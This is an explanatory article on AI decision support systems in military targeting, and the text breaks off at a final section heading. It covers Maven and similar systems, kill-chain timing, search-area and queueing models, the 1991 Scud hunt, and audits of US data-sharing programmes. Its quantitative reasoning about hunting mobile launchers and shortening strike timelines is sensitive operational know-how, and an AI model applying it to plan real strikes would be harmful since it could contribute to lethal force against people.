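# AI decision support in military command: getting predictions to commanders in time

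## What military decision support is and where the delay arises

An AI decision support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to gather data, produce findings or options, and pass them to the people who decide. It has no authority to order an attack. Armed forces use such systems to find targets, forecast an enemy's moves and compare plans. The best known is the Maven Smart System, which US forces run on software from Palantir. Ukraine has Delta, and Israel has adopted the Gospel and Lavender. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision support back to the 1970s, when the software relied on intricate decision trees. Developers now train models on large volumes of data instead.

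The output of these systems is uncertain, so someone needs time to check it before anyone acts on it. It also goes out of date, so the check must leave the commander time to use it while it is still true. Most of the steps between a sensor and an order take time, and AI shortens some of them far more than others.

### What the software does

*Beyond Targeting*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines military decision support systems by six functions: ingest, generate, enable, automate, share and interface (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). The system ingests sensor reports, imagery, unit positions, weather, logistics records and social media, links them in one store of knowledge, and keeps that store current. It generates findings from the store to suit each user's job. An air defender sees possible threats and the units able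 to intercept them, while a logistics planner sees which units will soon run short of ammunition. The system also enables users to build their own displays and workflows, and it automates steps that follow a decision, such as writing a correctly formatted fire order. It shares the store with other authorised users, filtering for secrecy and for the capacity of their data links. It also interfaces with older military systems, so users don't have to retype coordinates from one screen into another.

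Several of these functions need little that a computer scientist would call AI. They save the time that staffs spend copying and reformatting data and reconciling two versions of the same spreadsheet. In the two cases that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco studied, ammunition resupply and air planning, the main obstacle was getting access to data that individual units keep in their own slides and spreadsheets, which was harder than writing the software.

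The automate function brings decision support close to being a weapon. Maven can send target data and fire orders to artillery units, but only after a person approves. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without that approval. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, retired US Army general Ross Coffman gives the example of a weapon that fires automatically when a sensor detects movement. Wood and colleagues treat decision support and autonomous weapons as separate categories, each with its own problems. Some equipment can work either way, such as the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems, which date from the 1980s and engage incoming missiles by themselves once an operator switches on that mode.

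In practice the boundary depends on how carefully people review what they approve. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, says in O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target. An operator who approves whatever the system recommends still holds the authority to decide but adds little judgement.

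### Four kinds of prediction

A prediction is any uncertain model output that someone offers for a decision, even when it concerns the present. The simplest kind is a label that identifies an object, such as "missile launcher" beside a shape in an image. The label is already either right or wrong, and a second look may settle which. Models usually attach a confidence score to the label, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that a wrong label can have a high score.

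A prediction of where an object will be depends on what moves it. Physical laws tightly constrain the path of a missile in unpowered flight, but they constrain a truck's path much less because the driver can turn off the road or stop.

Predicting what an opponent will do is even harder. A CSET study of decision support for senior commanders separates predictions based on physical laws from those involving human interaction, which lack accurate models and direct observations. It treats uncertainty about questions such as what the enemy will do next as irreducible. Better software can narrow the range of answers, but a commander who waits for certainty will not decide before the enemy moves.

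Estimates of how a plan will turn out draw on all of these and on how one's own side will perform, and nobody can check them by looking again. The US military's manual on joint targeting, *JP 3-60* (2018), cautions that estimates of a weapon's effect hold only for particular conditions and that small changes can invalidate them. Those estimates also don't account for whether the aircraft will survive to reach the target.

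### The kill chain and Boyd's loop

The kill chain is the military sequence for attacking a target: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. In *JP 3-60*, staffs first find something that may be worth attacking. They then fix it by confirming its identity and location and estimating how long it will stay vulnerable. They track it by keeping sensors on it. If the sensors lose it, the staff will probably have to fix it again, and perhaps find it again. In the "target" step, they check the proposed attack against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, choose a weapon, clear friendly forces from the area and obtain a decision. They then engage the target by ordering and carrying out the attack, and assess its effects. The steps can overlap. Finding, fixing, tracking and assessing depend heavily on sensors, whereas targeting and engaging depend on labour, available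 forces and decisions.

The targeting process depends heavily on how much notice a staff has. Deliberate targeting works through lists of targets that staffs have researched, validated and ranked in advance, and for aircraft it follows a 72-hour planning cycle. Dynamic targeting, for targets that appear or move during operations, is quicker, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that commanders reserve only a small number of aircraft for it, so it cannot handle a long list of targets. Planned targets also go through the kill chain on the day of the attack, so that staff can confirm that the earlier decisions still hold.

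John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot who died in 1997, described conflict as a contest between decision loops. Each side observes, orients itself by making sense of what it has observed, decides and acts, and its action changes what both sides observe next. The introduction to Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018) says that commanders and news anchors credited the US victory in the 1991 Gulf War to "getting inside the enemy's decision cycle". Many people concluded that the side with the faster loop wins.

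Boyd's own briefing, *Organic Design for Command and Control* (2026, a new edition of a text last printed in 1987), calls orientation "the most important part" of the loop, because experience, culture and a person's picture of the situation shape what they notice and decide. Speed matters too, but largely as a result of commanders and subordinates seeing a situation in similar ways, which leaves them less to explain to one another. Boyd opened by complaining that the US military responded to command failures, such as the evacuation of Saigon, with more sensors, computers and satellites. Tremblay's *Shaping and Adapting*, a Marine Corps University paper, calls the emphasis on absolute speed a common misunderstanding. Wood and colleagues place decision support first in the observing and orienting parts of the loop, and then in the ranking of options for a decision. The objection therefore applies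 directly to decision support, since a faster loop brings the wrong action sooner if the software's picture of the situation is wrong.

### A mobile missile launcher, step by step

Mobile missile launchers have long been among the hardest targets to attack in time. During the 1991 Gulf War, coalition forces observed 42 of Iraq's 88 Scud missile launches, but their aircraft got close enough to release weapons in only eight cases. An Atlantic Council account citing RAND Corporation research reports no confirmed launcher kills. In *Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets*, a RAND study for the Air Force, Vick, Moore and colleagues (2002) wanted to cut the time from detection to destruction from hours or days to minutes. Forces would have to watch wide areas, filter out false targets automatically, get a sharp image to a controller with authority to order strikes, and hit the target before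 it escaped.

An invented example shows where the delay arises. Its timings loosely follow Iranian practice. According to Ynetnews' *Game-changer partnership*, crews can fire a solid-fuelled missile within minutes of bringing it out, but fuelling a liquid-fuelled one takes several dozen minutes in the open. At 14:00 a truck carrying a liquid-fuelled missile leaves its cover under a bridge and parks at a launch site nearby. The crew will fire at 14:40 and drive off.

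A drone is patrolling the district, but its camera covers a small area at a time, so four minutes pass before it captures an image of the truck at 14:04. Transmission takes another minute because several drones share the radio link and the image has to queue. At 14:05, a detection model takes two seconds to mark the vehicle as a probable launcher. Without the model, the image might have waited much longer for an analyst. Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his forces often left a lot of information unused because they had too few analysts.

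Fusion, which combines this label with other evidence, takes until 14:10. The software immediately has a radio intercept from the same area, but the radar report that would confirm a heavy vehicle arrives five minutes late. Recommendation takes another three minutes. The software proposes a nearby rocket battery or an aircraft eight minutes' flight away. The battery's ammunition count dates from that morning, so an officer phones to check, learns that the right rockets have run out, and forwards the aircraft option at 14:13.

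Approval takes nine minutes. Staff make sure that the vehicle is not a fuel tanker, estimate the danger to civilians, consult the list of protected sites and check for friendly forces nearby. The officer who can approve the strike is busy with another one for three of those minutes. *JP 3-60* allows much of this work to begin while sensors are still fixing and tracking the target, which can shorten the wait without skipping any checks. The order takes two minutes to reach the pilot, who has to understand it and read back the coordinates. The bomb hits at 14:33, after eight minutes of flight and one minute for its release and fall. Smoke then hides the site, and assessment takes until 14:45, when another drone confirms that the launcher is destroyed. If the bomb had missed, the staff would have found out five minutes after the missile's launch.

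The attack succeeds with seven minutes to spare. Detection takes two seconds of the 33 minutes between the truck's appearance and the explosion, so a faster detector would save almost nothing. An up-to-date ammunition count or an earlier start on the approval checks could save several minutes. Against a solid-fuelled missile, the same chain would probably fail even if everyone in it did their job well.

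### Decision windows

The decision window is the period in which an order can still have the intended effect. For the invented launcher, it closes at 14:40. Missile defence allows much less time. Short-range missiles can cross the Gulf in minutes, according to *Iran's Evolving Missile and Drone Threat* (2026), a paper from the US defence policy institute JINSA. Radar operators need some of that time to establish a track and the interceptor needs some to fly, which may leave only seconds for the decision. The window for an air campaign plan is far longer.

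| Decision | Approximate window | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to intercept a short-range missile | Seconds, within a flight of minutes | An interceptor can no longer reach the missile in time |
| Whether to strike a launcher in the open | Minutes with solid fuel, several dozen minutes with liquid fuel | The crew fires and drives off |
| Which targets to put in an air campaign plan | Days | Planners issue the orders for that day's flights |

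### Latency, data age and throughput

Latency is the time between an event and the moment information about it can be used. For a single step, it is the time that step takes. In the launcher case, the recommendation reaches the approving staff 13 minutes after the truck appears. Data age is the time since the observation behind a prediction, no matter how recently a computer produced the prediction. At 14:13 the recommendation is new, but the drone's image is nine minutes old. By the time the bomb lands, the image is 29 minutes old, and a truck that drove off at 40 kilometres an hour just after the camera passed could be 19 kilometres away. A drone that stays over the truck keeps the data fresh even if approval takes just as long.

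The gap can be much longer for a building, because a new recommendation may be based on a very old record. *JP 3-60* calls for giving intelligence agencies a chance to raise their concerns again before an attack, especially when considerable time has passed since the target was validated.

Throughput, the number of cases a staff handles per hour, can rise while latency stays the same. Ten teams that each need an hour per target produce ten targets an hour, but each target still takes an hour.

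Public claims about speed often confuse these measures. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote that AI can turn processes that take hours or even days "into seconds". His claim concerns the latency of particular processes, which are only some of those between sensor and strike. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco compare labour, reporting that 20 people in a US Army corps using Maven did targeting work that had required 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. The figures from the 2026 war against Iran measure throughput. O'Connor reports more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours, and the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, declared under oath that US forces had used AI to hit 2,000 targets within 96 hours. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but that average doesn't show how long staff spent on any one target or how old their information was, since a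 force that had prepared its list for months could strike at the same rate.

A high rate of strikes also does not solve the problem of moving targets. The total in Iran had reached 13,000 after a month, and O'Connor writes that by July Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Yet The Irish Times' *Inside Iran's underground missile cities battered but still firing* (2026) reports that US intelligence assessments estimated that about 70 per cent of Iran's mobile launchers had survived. Israel had said in April that most launchers were out of action. Slow targeting is only one possible reason so many launchers survived, since Iranian crews also dug their way out of bombed tunnels. Other crews had dispersed their launchers and hidden them in barns, in thickets and under bridges, as The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran's ballistic missile crews* (2026) reported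 in the war's second week.

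## How delay reduces the value of a prediction

A recommendation to strike a mobile missile launcher may be wrong within ten minutes because the crew has driven it away, while a recommendation to strike a bridge can still be right a day later. How much a delay reduces a recommendation's value depends on how fast the target changes, how often sensors observe it, which steps cause the delay and how many other cases are waiting.

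### Search area

Suppose a drone sees a truck and then loses it. If the truck can drive in any direction at speed v, then after a delay t it could be anywhere in a circle of radius v × t:

area = π × (v × t)²

A truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour, for example, can be up to 2 kilometres from its last known position after 3 minutes, so searchers have to cover about 12.6 square kilometres. After 15 minutes it can be up to 10 kilometres away, and the search area is about 314 square kilometres. A delay five times as long therefore makes the search area 25 times as large.

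The formula gives an upper limit, since the driver may stop or turn back. If only one road runs past the site, the searchers need to check 20 kilometres of road after 15 minutes, and that length grows in proportion to the delay rather than to its square. The formula also requires an exact starting position. If the first report could be a kilometre off, the radius after 3 minutes is 3 kilometres instead of 2, which more than doubles the area. After 15 minutes, the same error increases the area by only about a fifth.

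Naval analysts developed this kind of reasoning during the Second World War. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) traces the theory of optimal search to a US Navy research group that wanted an efficient way to detect hostile submarines. A burning, torpedoed ship marked a place where a submarine had recently been, which analysts call a "flaming datum". The expanding circle around it is the "farthest-on circle". *The Diesel Submarine Flaming Datum Problem* (Hohzaki and Washburn, 2001) adds a limit on the submarine's energy. At 15 knots underwater, a typical diesel submarine would drain its battery in about 2.3 hours, so the circle cannot keep growing at that rate.

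*Offensive Search*, a chapter on anti-submarine operations in that war, gives results from real hunts in which ships had attacked a submarine and then lost contact. The ships found the submarine again in ten of 19 cases when they resumed searching after an average of 22 minutes, and in three of 12 when the average delay was 90 minutes. The samples are small, but the lower success rate after a longer delay fits the theory. The chapter's calculations use a submerged speed of three knots, or 5.6 kilometres an hour. At that speed a submarine takes 22 minutes to travel two kilometres, while the invented truck takes three. Forces hunting vehicles therefore have much less time than the wartime navies had.

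According to the chapter, following up an old contact is better than patrolling the whole area as long as a square mile near the contact is more likely to hold a submarine than a square mile elsewhere. For a surfaced submarine moving at 10 to 20 knots, following up remained better for about 10 to 20 hours. Similarly, an old report of a launcher still has some value as long as it narrows the search more than general knowledge of where launchers operate.

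Alan Washburn of the US Naval Postgraduate School later applied the naval method to missile launchers, because a launch reveals the launcher's position much as a torpedo attack reveals a submarine's. In Washburn (1993), in *TBMs and the Flaming Datum Problem*, the chance of finding the launcher is

P = 1 − e^(−S / (π × v² × t))

Here S is the area a searcher covers per hour, v is the launcher's speed and t is the time between the launch and the searcher's arrival. At each moment, the detection rate is S divided by the area of the circle. The formula adds up this rate over an endless search. It assumes that the target could be anywhere in the circle and has no shelter. Washburn had compared this kind of model with 295 trials in which military officers played the searcher and the target, and the results agreed.

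A hypothetical drone flies at 200 kilometres an hour and sees a strip two kilometres wide, so it can search 400 square kilometres an hour. If it arrives 3 minutes after the truck leaves, it has an 80 per cent chance of finding the truck. If it arrives after 15 minutes, the chance is 27 per cent, and searching for longer cannot raise it because the area the truck could have reached grows faster than the drone can search it. Halving the delay raises the chance of finding the truck as much as doubling the number of drones.

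A longer delay also increases the number of weapons an attacker needs. In *Time-Critical Targeting*, Marzolf (2004) considered a small missile that would search 25 square miles for a target on its own. Against a vehicle moving at 35 miles an hour, an attacker would need five of these missiles 10 minutes after the vehicle left and 39 after 30 minutes.

### Data age

So far the delay has started when a sensor last saw the target. Often that was well before anyone opened the image. If a sensor observes a place every T minutes and each observation takes D minutes to process, the average age of the newest available observation is

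average age = D + T/2

An image is D minutes old when it reaches the staff. It remains their newest image until the next one arrives T minutes later, when it is D + T minutes old. On average, their newest image is therefore D + T/2 minutes old.

In a hypothetical case, a satellite passes over an area every 120 minutes and each image takes 20 minutes to process, so the newest available image is 80 minutes old on average. If AI cut processing to one minute, the average age would fall only to 61 minutes, because most of it comes from waiting for the next pass. A second satellite that halved the interval to 60 minutes would bring the average down to 50 minutes, even with 20-minute processing. A truck that left at 40 kilometres an hour just after the image was taken could be 53 kilometres away after 80 minutes and 41 kilometres away after 61. Neither image would help much in finding the truck,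 though either would probably be recent enough to locate a bridge.

These averages hold if the passes are evenly spaced, every image is usable and the staff look at random times. If the gaps alternated between 60 and 180 minutes, the average age would rise by 15 minutes with the same number of passes, because a random look is more likely to fall in a long gap. If cloud spoiled every second image, the interval between usable images would double to 240 minutes, and the average age would be 121 minutes even with one-minute processing.

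Faster processing helps much more when the sensor records continuously. With a new image every minute, cutting processing time from 20 minutes to one reduces the average age of the latest available image from 20.5 minutes to 1.5. Faster processing also helps staff who time their decisions to follow each satellite pass, because they can work from an image that is one minute old instead of 20.

### The steps that stay slow

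Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, argued in 1967 that speeding up one part of a computing job has limited value because the other parts still take as long as before. Amdahl's law applies equally to a kill chain:

new total = time for the other steps + (old time for the improved step ÷ speed-up)

Suppose, hypothetically, that a decision chain takes 60 minutes, 20 of which go to analysis. If AI makes the analysis ten times faster, it takes two minutes and the whole chain takes 42, so the chain is about 1.4 times as fast. Even if the analysis were instant, the chain would still take 40 minutes.

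The 18 minutes saved may still decide the outcome. A launcher that stays in the open for 50 minutes would escape the old chain but not the new one. If it leaves after 30 minutes, it escapes both, and the faster analysis doesn't help unless the force also shortens another step.

The calculation is correct only if the steps happen one after another and speeding up one does not change the others. If steps overlap, speeding one up may save no time overall. For example, if an aircraft needs 25 minutes to reach the area and analysts work during the flight, cutting their work from 20 minutes to two does not make the attack happen sooner.

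Washburn gives a more realistic example, with four aircraft covering a country the size of Iraq, each on patrol a tenth of the time. The nearest aircraft takes an average of 50 minutes to reach a launch site. With no communications delay, the search eventually finds 65 per cent of the launchers. A 15-minute delay lowers that only to 58 per cent, because the flight takes much longer than the delay. Under the same assumptions, keeping four times as many aircraft on patrol would halve the average flight time, but would cost far more than a better radio link.

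### Queues and backlogs

Faster analysis can also slow a later step by sending it more work. Suppose reviewers work as one team, take cases in order and clear an average of 60 an hour. If 50 cases an hour arrive, some will still have to wait, because real cases arrive in bursts and some take longer than others. No case would wait if they arrived at regular intervals and each took exactly a minute.

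The simplest model in queueing theory has one team, arrivals at random times and checks of random length. (Mathematicians call it M/M/1.) If the team can clear μ cases an hour and λ arrive, then

average time in the system = 1 / (μ − λ) hours

With 50 arrivals an hour, a case takes six minutes on average, with five spent waiting and one being checked. This total rises steeply as the arrival rate approaches the team's capacity.

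| Cases arriving per hour (invented; capacity 60) | Average time from arrival to end of check |
|---|---|
| 30 | 2 minutes |
| 50 | 6 minutes |
| 55 | 12 minutes |
| 58 | 30 minutes |
| 80 | No stable average; the backlog grows by 20 cases an hour |

If faster analysis raised arrivals from 50 an hour to 58, the average time in review would rise by 24 minutes, which is more than the 18 minutes saved in the 60-minute chain. This would happen even if the extra cases were false alarms, because they also take up a reviewer's time.

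At 80 cases an hour, the backlog reaches 160 after eight hours, and a case that arrives then waits two hours and 40 minutes. The same team can keep up only by cutting the average check from 60 seconds to 45. That pace only matches the average rate of arrivals, so queues would still form during bursts. To get back to an average of six minutes, the team would have to cut the average check to 40 seconds. A commander who looked only at throughput would see 80 cases an hour instead of 60 and might not notice that each check was a third shorter.

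A second team sharing the same queue would bring the average below two minutes without changing the checks. Software could also remove duplicates and weak cases before they reached the reviewers, but if it wrongly discarded a real target, nobody would notice. Taking the newest case first would give the team a chance to act on some moving targets in time, but older cases would expire at the back of the queue. There is less reason to do this for planned targets that don't move.

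### Deciding now or waiting

Some delay is useful because it brings better information. Whether to wait depends on how the new information could change the decision and on the chance that the opportunity will be gone by the time the information arrives.

In a hypothetical case, a commander believes that a parked vehicle is 70 per cent likely to be a launcher and 30 per cent likely to be a decoy. Destroying a launcher gains 100 points. Bombing a decoy loses 50 points, because it uses up weapons that the aircraft may need for a real launcher. The expected value of attacking at once is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 50 = 55 points.

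The commander could instead wait for a second image that will show whether the vehicle is a launcher, and attack only if it is. Suppose that launchers leave at random times after an average stay of an hour. The chance that one is still there after t minutes is e^(−t/60). If the image takes 10 minutes, that chance is 85 per cent and waiting is worth about 59 points. If it takes 20 minutes, the chance is 72 per cent and waiting is worth about 50. The commander should therefore wait if the image takes 10 minutes but not if it takes 20. The break-even delay is between 14 and 15 minutes.

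If the vehicle might be a bus full of people, and hitting the bus loses 500 points, attacking at once has an expected value of minus 80. Waiting is then better however long the image takes, and if no image is coming, the commander should not attack. Someone has to choose these penalties, because the software cannot work them out from the image. The law may also forbid an attack on such weak evidence, whatever its expected value.

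Waiting has no value when the commander would do the same thing whatever the image showed. It does less harm when other work can continue during the wait. If the aircraft needs 10 minutes to arrive anyway, the commander can send it at once and cancel the attack if the second image shows a decoy. The wait then doesn't delay the attack, although the aircraft is unavailable for other targets while it flies.

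Another approach is to position weapons before the target appears. Marzolf recommended that the US Air Force develop small munitions that could circle over likely launch areas and attack a launcher when it emerged. This removes most of the flight time, but it works only if someone can forecast the right area early enough to get the munitions there.

### The 1991 Scud hunt

During the 1991 Gulf War, the US-led coalition tried to destroy Iraqi Scud launchers that could leave faster than it could respond, and it overestimated how much time it would have. Soviet crews took as long as 90 minutes to set up and fire a Scud, but Iraqi crews had cut this to less than half an hour without the coalition's planners knowing, according to William Rosenau's 2001 RAND study, *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets*. Time's *Iraq* reports that the United States also expected crews to need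 half an hour to pack up and leave after a launch, but some were gone in six minutes.

Word of a launch passed from a satellite to the air command centre in Riyadh, then to a command aircraft and then to a strike aircraft. The National Interest's *The First Gulf War Shows How Hard It Is to Stop* puts this relay at 30 minutes or more. That might just have been quick enough against a crew following Soviet practice, but it was far too slow against the fastest Iraqi crews. The same satellite data was still useful for warning people in the missile's path, who got six minutes' notice according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two*.

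The Pentagon estimated that a launcher could get five miles from its launch site in ten minutes. An aircraft could then have to search 78 square miles, the area of a circle with a five-mile radius, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*. After 50 minutes at the same speed, the area would be nearly 2,000 square miles.

Even with soldiers on the ground, the coalition took 50 minutes or more to bomb a target after identifying it, according to Rosenau. British special forces in western Iraq sent their reports to Riyadh, which relayed them through a radar aircraft to the strike aircraft. At first there was no agreed procedure, and the teams had to call pilots on an emergency frequency. Strikes still took 50 minutes or more after the coalition set up procedures and sent liaison officers to Riyadh. The Air Force had estimated 30 to 40 minutes for similar teams in Laos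 in the 1960s. Some British soldiers became so frustrated with the delay that they attacked launchers themselves with shoulder-fired missiles.

Speed was only part of the problem. Aircraft were already circling over suspected launch areas, but even when crews saw a launcher, they could seldom aim well enough to release weapons. A launcher looked almost the same as an ordinary truck on their infrared and radar sensors. Iraq also used realistic decoys, disguised supply vehicles as civilian buses, and hid launchers in culverts, under bridges and in concealed pens beside the highways. On the first night of the air campaign, the coalition bombed fixed launch sites that turned out to be decoys. Iraq had already dispersed its mobile launchers and relied entirely on them for the rest of the war.

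These problems greatly affect Washburn's calculation. He estimated that searchers would find 65 per cent of launchers, assuming that there were no shelters and that the sensor could see a strip 10 miles wide, a width he chose arbitrarily. With a strip one mile wide, the same formula gives about 13 per cent. In this model, poor identification therefore reduces the share of launchers found far more than a 15-minute communications delay does. A modern detection model might have helped the aircrews most if it could have told a launcher from a truck, while making the same uncertain identification faster would have helped much less.

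The coalition flew more than 4,700 sorties, by Marzolf's count, in the hunt for Iraq's mobile launchers without a confirmed kill, though it may have destroyed a few, according to the US Air Force's official survey of the war. UN inspectors later found that Iraq still had 19 mobile launchers and 62 complete missiles.

Defenders of the hunt argued that it had at least slowed the Iraqi crews down. Iraq fired 33 missiles in the first week, or 4.7 a day, and 55 in the remaining 36 days, or 1.5 a day. It had not simply run out, because it still had 62 missiles left. Crews who have to keep moving and hiding have less time to fire, so a force can reduce launches even if it arrives too late to destroy the launchers. But the rate rose again in the last week, which suggests that the crews had adapted. Rosenau also points out that after the first week Iraq fired at Israel and at the Arab states at about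 the same rate, although coalition ground teams were hunting only in the west, where the missiles aimed at Israel came from. This is evidence that the ground teams did not reduce launches, but it is weaker evidence about the air patrols, which covered both areas.

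## Moving data from sensors to the model

Before a model can label a launcher, a sensor has to be pointed at the right place and its data has to reach a computer. The data may have to wait for a ground station or a radio link, be converted into another format, or be held at the boundary of a classified network. These delays make the data older by the time the model receives it, and a faster model does not reduce them.

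### Looking and downloading

A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about 95 minutes, but the planet turns by about 24 degrees in that time, which shifts the satellite's track some 2,600 kilometres west at the equator. A single satellite may therefore take a day or more to image the same place again. Operators shorten the gap by flying many satellites in different orbits. Ordinary cameras can't photograph the ground through cloud or in darkness, but radar satellites can image it in both conditions. A drone can watch one place for hours if it can get past air defences.

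A satellite in low orbit then has to send the image to a ground station, and it can reach a given station for only about ten minutes per pass. If the next station is 10,000 kilometres further along the track, the satellite takes about 24 minutes to get there. Operators can avoid that wait by relaying the image through other satellites. They can also run the model on the satellite and send only the result, which needs much less bandwidth.

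### Central and edge processing

Central processing sends raw data to a distant computing centre, while edge processing runs the model on or near the sensor. The choice depends largely on how long the data takes to send, which is its size in bits divided by the speed of the link. A 1-gigabyte image contains 8 billion bits, so sending it over a link of 10 megabits per second takes 800 seconds.

| What the sensor sends | Size | Over 10 megabits per second | Over 115 kilobits per second |
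|---|---|---|---|
| The whole image | 1 gigabyte | 13 minutes 20 seconds | 19 hours |
| A crop around the object | 1 megabyte | 0.8 seconds | 69 seconds |
| A detection: label, position, time and confidence | 10 kilobytes | 8 milliseconds | 0.7 seconds |

These times apply only if nobody else is using the link and no data needs resending. They exclude the signal's travel time, which is about a quarter of a second through a communications satellite 36,000 kilometres up.

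Suppose that a drone's small onboard computer takes 30 seconds to search the image and a computing centre takes two. Over the 10-megabit link, edge processing delivers the detection after 30 seconds and central processing after 802 seconds. The onboard computer takes 28 seconds longer to search the image but avoids more than 13 minutes of transmission. Central processing is as fast only if the link carries about 286 megabits per second, which is easy for an optical fibre but hard for most radios in the field. With a link that fast, the computing centre is usually the better choice, because it can run a larger model and compare the image with other sources.

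False alarms can cancel the time saved by sending crops instead of the whole image. A thousand 1-megabyte crops take as long to send as the whole 1-gigabyte image, so an oversensitive detector can fill the link with pictures of ordinary trucks.

A commander who receives only the label "missile launcher, 87 per cent" from a drone can't check whether the vehicle is actually a fuel tanker or whether people are standing beside it. Analysts can't run a second model on the image or compare it with last week's. They also can't find a launcher that the first model missed, because the drone sent nothing about it. If the drone overwrites its recordings, investigators will have no image to examine after a mistaken strike.

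A crop lets a person check the vehicle but shows little of its surroundings. If each pixel covers 30 centimetres and takes up one byte, a 1-megabyte crop covers a square of about 300 metres. A clinic 200 metres east of the vehicle would be outside it. A sensible compromise is to send the detection first and the crop straight after it, and to keep the full image on board in case staff request it. The full image would take 13 minutes to arrive, or about 80 seconds if the drone can compress the file to a tenth of its size without losing the details that matter.

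### Link 16 and the relay satellites

Tactical data links are radio networks that carry short, standardised messages between military units. Link 16, the main one for US and NATO aircraft, ships and air defences, divides each second into 128 time slots, and users transmit in the slots allotted to them. Its messages include information such as an aircraft's position, speed and identity. The radios hop between 51 frequencies, which makes them harder to jam. Common data rates run from about 30 to 115 kilobits per second, so Link 16 is far better suited to sending detections than images.

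Taking turns to transmit adds a short delay. A unit that transmits once every 12 seconds holds a new report for six seconds on average. In 12 seconds an airliner moves about three kilometres and the hypothetical truck about 130 metres, so the delay matters much more for air defence than for hunting vehicles.

Link 16 also needs a line of sight between the two radios, so aircraft at high altitude can reach each other over several hundred kilometres, but a hill can block the signal between vehicles on the ground. The Space Development Agency, part of the US Space Force, is building a network of low-orbit satellites to relay the signals. Before the first 21 operational relay satellites launched, Defense Daily's *SDA Looks to Next Year for Operational Utility of Tranche 1* reported that connecting them to forces in the field might take another four to six months.

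The satellites are also meant to pass data to one another by laser. An image could then travel through the network to a satellite above a ground station, which would remove most of the 24-minute wait. The agency has not shown that this works at scale. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the agency's demonstration satellites in *Laser Communications* (2025). By December 2024, one of the four contractors had demonstrated three of eight planned laser capabilities, another had demonstrated one, and the other two had demonstrated none.

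GAO recommended that the agency show a working network in orbit before launching the next group. The agency replied that it had already shown in a laboratory that such a network was possible. It launched the first satellites of the next group in September 2025 and finished work on the demonstration satellites without linking them into the planned network. Breaking Defense (2026) reported in March that the agency was at least three months late in showing that its first operational satellites could communicate by laser.

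### Formats, secrecy and allies

Data that reaches a headquarters can still be unusable. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that many sensors have their own data formats and that before Maven some analysts worked from printouts collected from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that people had spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. These figures are his recollection rather than a measurement, but if they are roughly right, instant analysis would have saved 3 per cent of their time, while halving the gathering time would have saved almost half.

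Staff often retype data to move it between formats, which GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) calls the "swivel chair" approach. Software can do the conversion, but connecting each of ten systems to all the others takes 45 connections, compared with only ten if they use a common format. US Central Command's version of Maven already drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS.

Conversion can also introduce errors that nobody notices. If software records a report's arrival time as the observation time, an hour-old sighting looks new. Similarly, if two target databases don't exchange updates, one can keep an error that has been corrected in the other.

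Security rules add more delay. Armed forces keep data of different classification levels on separate networks, and staff move files between them through a cross-domain solution, a controlled gateway that can be automatic or manual. Officials told GAO that these transfers cause some of the largest delays in sharing command data. Analysts can also mark information NOFORN, which bars every foreign national from seeing it. The marking is hard to remove, even when officials agree that sharing the information would serve US interests.

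Even if the United States has agreements to share data with both Australia and Japan, it can't put them on the same network unless they have also agreed to share data with each other.

The planned solution is to protect each piece of data instead of each network. Every file would carry a tag stating who may see it, and software would check the tag against the user's identity. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD’s Implementation* (2025), from the Pentagon's inspector general, found that the department had no standard for these tags on the networks it shares with allies and was still sharing secrets through many separate bilateral networks. In March 2025, during the evaluation, the department approved a method for assessing the risks of the new approach. The public can't easily tell how much has improved since, because the inspector general classified all of DoW OIG's *Evaluation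 of the U.S. Indo-Pacific Command’s Intelligence Sharing with Coalition Partners* (2026).

Officials can also remove barriers too quickly. DoW OIG (2026) audited Advana, a Pentagon-wide data repository, and found that the department's AI office had connected 78 of 387 source systems without first making data-sharing agreements for them.

### The audits of CJADC2

Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is the US effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across services and allies. When it began in 2019, officials promised to connect "every sensor" to "every shooter". A senior Air Force official later told GAO that people had largely come to regard this idea as unrealistic and unhelpful.

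In April 2025, GAO reported that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide spending on CJADC2 or measure its progress. A document from October 2024 had made the aim clearer by listing 12 functions that the connected systems should perform. But the services and regional commands were still building their own systems, and officials at several commands couldn't explain how their projects contributed to CJADC2. The team leading CJADC2 said that some of the main obstacles, including classification, were outside its authority.

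GAO also found progress. Central Command said it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours after adopting tools from a series of Pentagon experiments, though this figure measures throughput rather than the age of the data. In another experiment, developers connected two large data systems so that planners could immediately see whether a plan would run into supply problems. Previously, planners had collected that information separately and combined it in documents and slides. Other units often didn't hear about such results because the Pentagon had no good way to share them.

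GAO recommended creating a framework, sharing lessons and dealing with the main obstacles. It still listed all three recommendations as open in February 2026. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Pentagon has since requested more than $2 billion for joint command software in fiscal 2027, up from about $240 million in 2026, to move beyond "fragmented deployments". Maven is central to that plan. A single platform could remove many of the conversions between systems, but officials had already told GAO that they feared becoming dependent on one supplier.

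### Data locked in unit files

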